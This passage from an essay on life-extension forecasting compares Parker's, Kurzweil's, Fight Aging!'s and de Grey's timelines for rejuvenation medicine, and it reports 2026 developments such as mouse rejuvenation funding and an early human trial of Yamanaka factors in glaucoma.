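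Better instruments can indirectly shorten the slow work of testing drugs in people. Most of the cost of a bad drug comes from these tests, so a laboratory that discards more bad candidates early avoids whole trials. A blood test that reliably measured biological age would save even more, because researchers could stop a trial after a year or two instead of waiting for deaths. But researchers would first have to follow patients long enough to prove that the test predicts how long they live.

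Politics can delay a whole field regardless of its instruments, as it did with embryonic stem cells in the United States while Parker was writing. Parker partly allowed for this, since he expected public belief to affect the pace too. But the public will believe when it sees results, and results need the funding that comes with public belief. De Grey hoped that long-lived mice would break this circle.

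### Kurzweil's dates for longer life

Parker compared the tools of biology with computers, but Kurzweil made a stronger claim about the same trend. He said in 2013 that longevity itself had become an information technology and was therefore subject to his law of accelerating returns. He said lifespans had barely risen because progress in medicine had been "hit-or-miss" and linear until then.

*A Look at Some of Ray Kurzweil's Predictions on Longevity* (Fight Aging!, April 2013) quotes an interview in which he expected that within 15 years, by 2028, medicine would be adding a year to life expectancy every year. A person's remaining life expectancy would then stop shrinking, because medical progress would add back the year that each passing year takes away. Later in 2013 he put his own chance of reaching that point at 80%.

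Fight Aging!'s *The Staggering Ongoing Cost of Failing to Aggressively Pursue the Development* quotes a figure that life expectancy in the United States rose by only 7% after 1980, or about five years over three decades or more. That puts g at about 0.15, so Kurzweil needs it to rise six- or sevenfold to reach 1. The slow gains so far could be the early part of an exponential trend, as he would argue, or part of a trend that will stay flat. The need for trials and approvals is a specific reason to doubt that medicine will improve the way the price of computing has.

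One reader complained in 2013 that Kurzweil's threshold was always 15 years away, and had also been 15 years away more than five years earlier. Even so, Kurzweil risked being proved wrong quite soon by naming a period, which Parker never did. In 2010 Kurzweil rated his own predictions 86% accurate, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), though some independent estimates were much lower.

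Fight Aging! agreed with Kurzweil about the direction of technology but called his dates "a few decades on the early side." It said a first version of the repair therapies was technically possible within two decades, and that the obstacles were persuasion and fundraising. Most researchers on ageing had other goals, and the few who wanted rejuvenation would probably spend the next twenty years working on prototypes and winning support. It said hundreds of millions of dollars, about the scale of spending Parker had asked for in 2004, would bring the work forward by twenty years.

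Parker and Kurzweil also disagreed about the means. Parker found it curious that Kurzweil did not publicly support SENS, and wondered whether Kurzweil expected swarms of medical nanorobots to make it unnecessary. Parker expected the medicine of the next four decades to work almost entirely by controlling cells and designing proteins, which puts nanorobots after about 2053. On the same blog in 2004, he had expected fully working ones in two to three decades, between 2024 and 2034. Although he criticized early dates, he had moved his own back by some twenty years in nine years.

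### Rejuvenation in mice and people by 2026

Advocates are still raising money for the mouse result that de Grey was counting on. In *Removing the pressure to rush*, David Wood (2026) asked for funding for a second phase of the Robust Mouse Rejuvenation experiments, which treat mice in middle age. Wood, who works part-time for the organisation behind the experiments, thinks they have a good chance of significantly extending the animals' healthy and total lifespans.

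Rejuvenation has reached its first safety tests in people. Stanford Center on Longevity's *Longevity Literacy* reports that the Boston company Life Biosciences began a trial in 18 people with glaucoma in March 2026. A harmless modified virus carries several Yamanaka factors, proteins that can return adult cells to a younger state, into the patients' eyes. Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto identified these proteins in 2006, the year before Parker's argument about instruments. Getting from that discovery to a safety trial in one organ took twenty years, while sequencing became thousands of times cheaper.

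The Stanford centre calls the trial only the first step on a "long, uncertain road" to approval. De Grey's goal is much more distant. The estimate that appears to be his defines "robust human rejuvenation" as treating 60-year-olds so thoroughly that they are not biologically 60 again until they are 90. It gives a 50% chance of achieving this within 25 years, if the work is funded, and at least a 10% chance of it taking more than 100 years.
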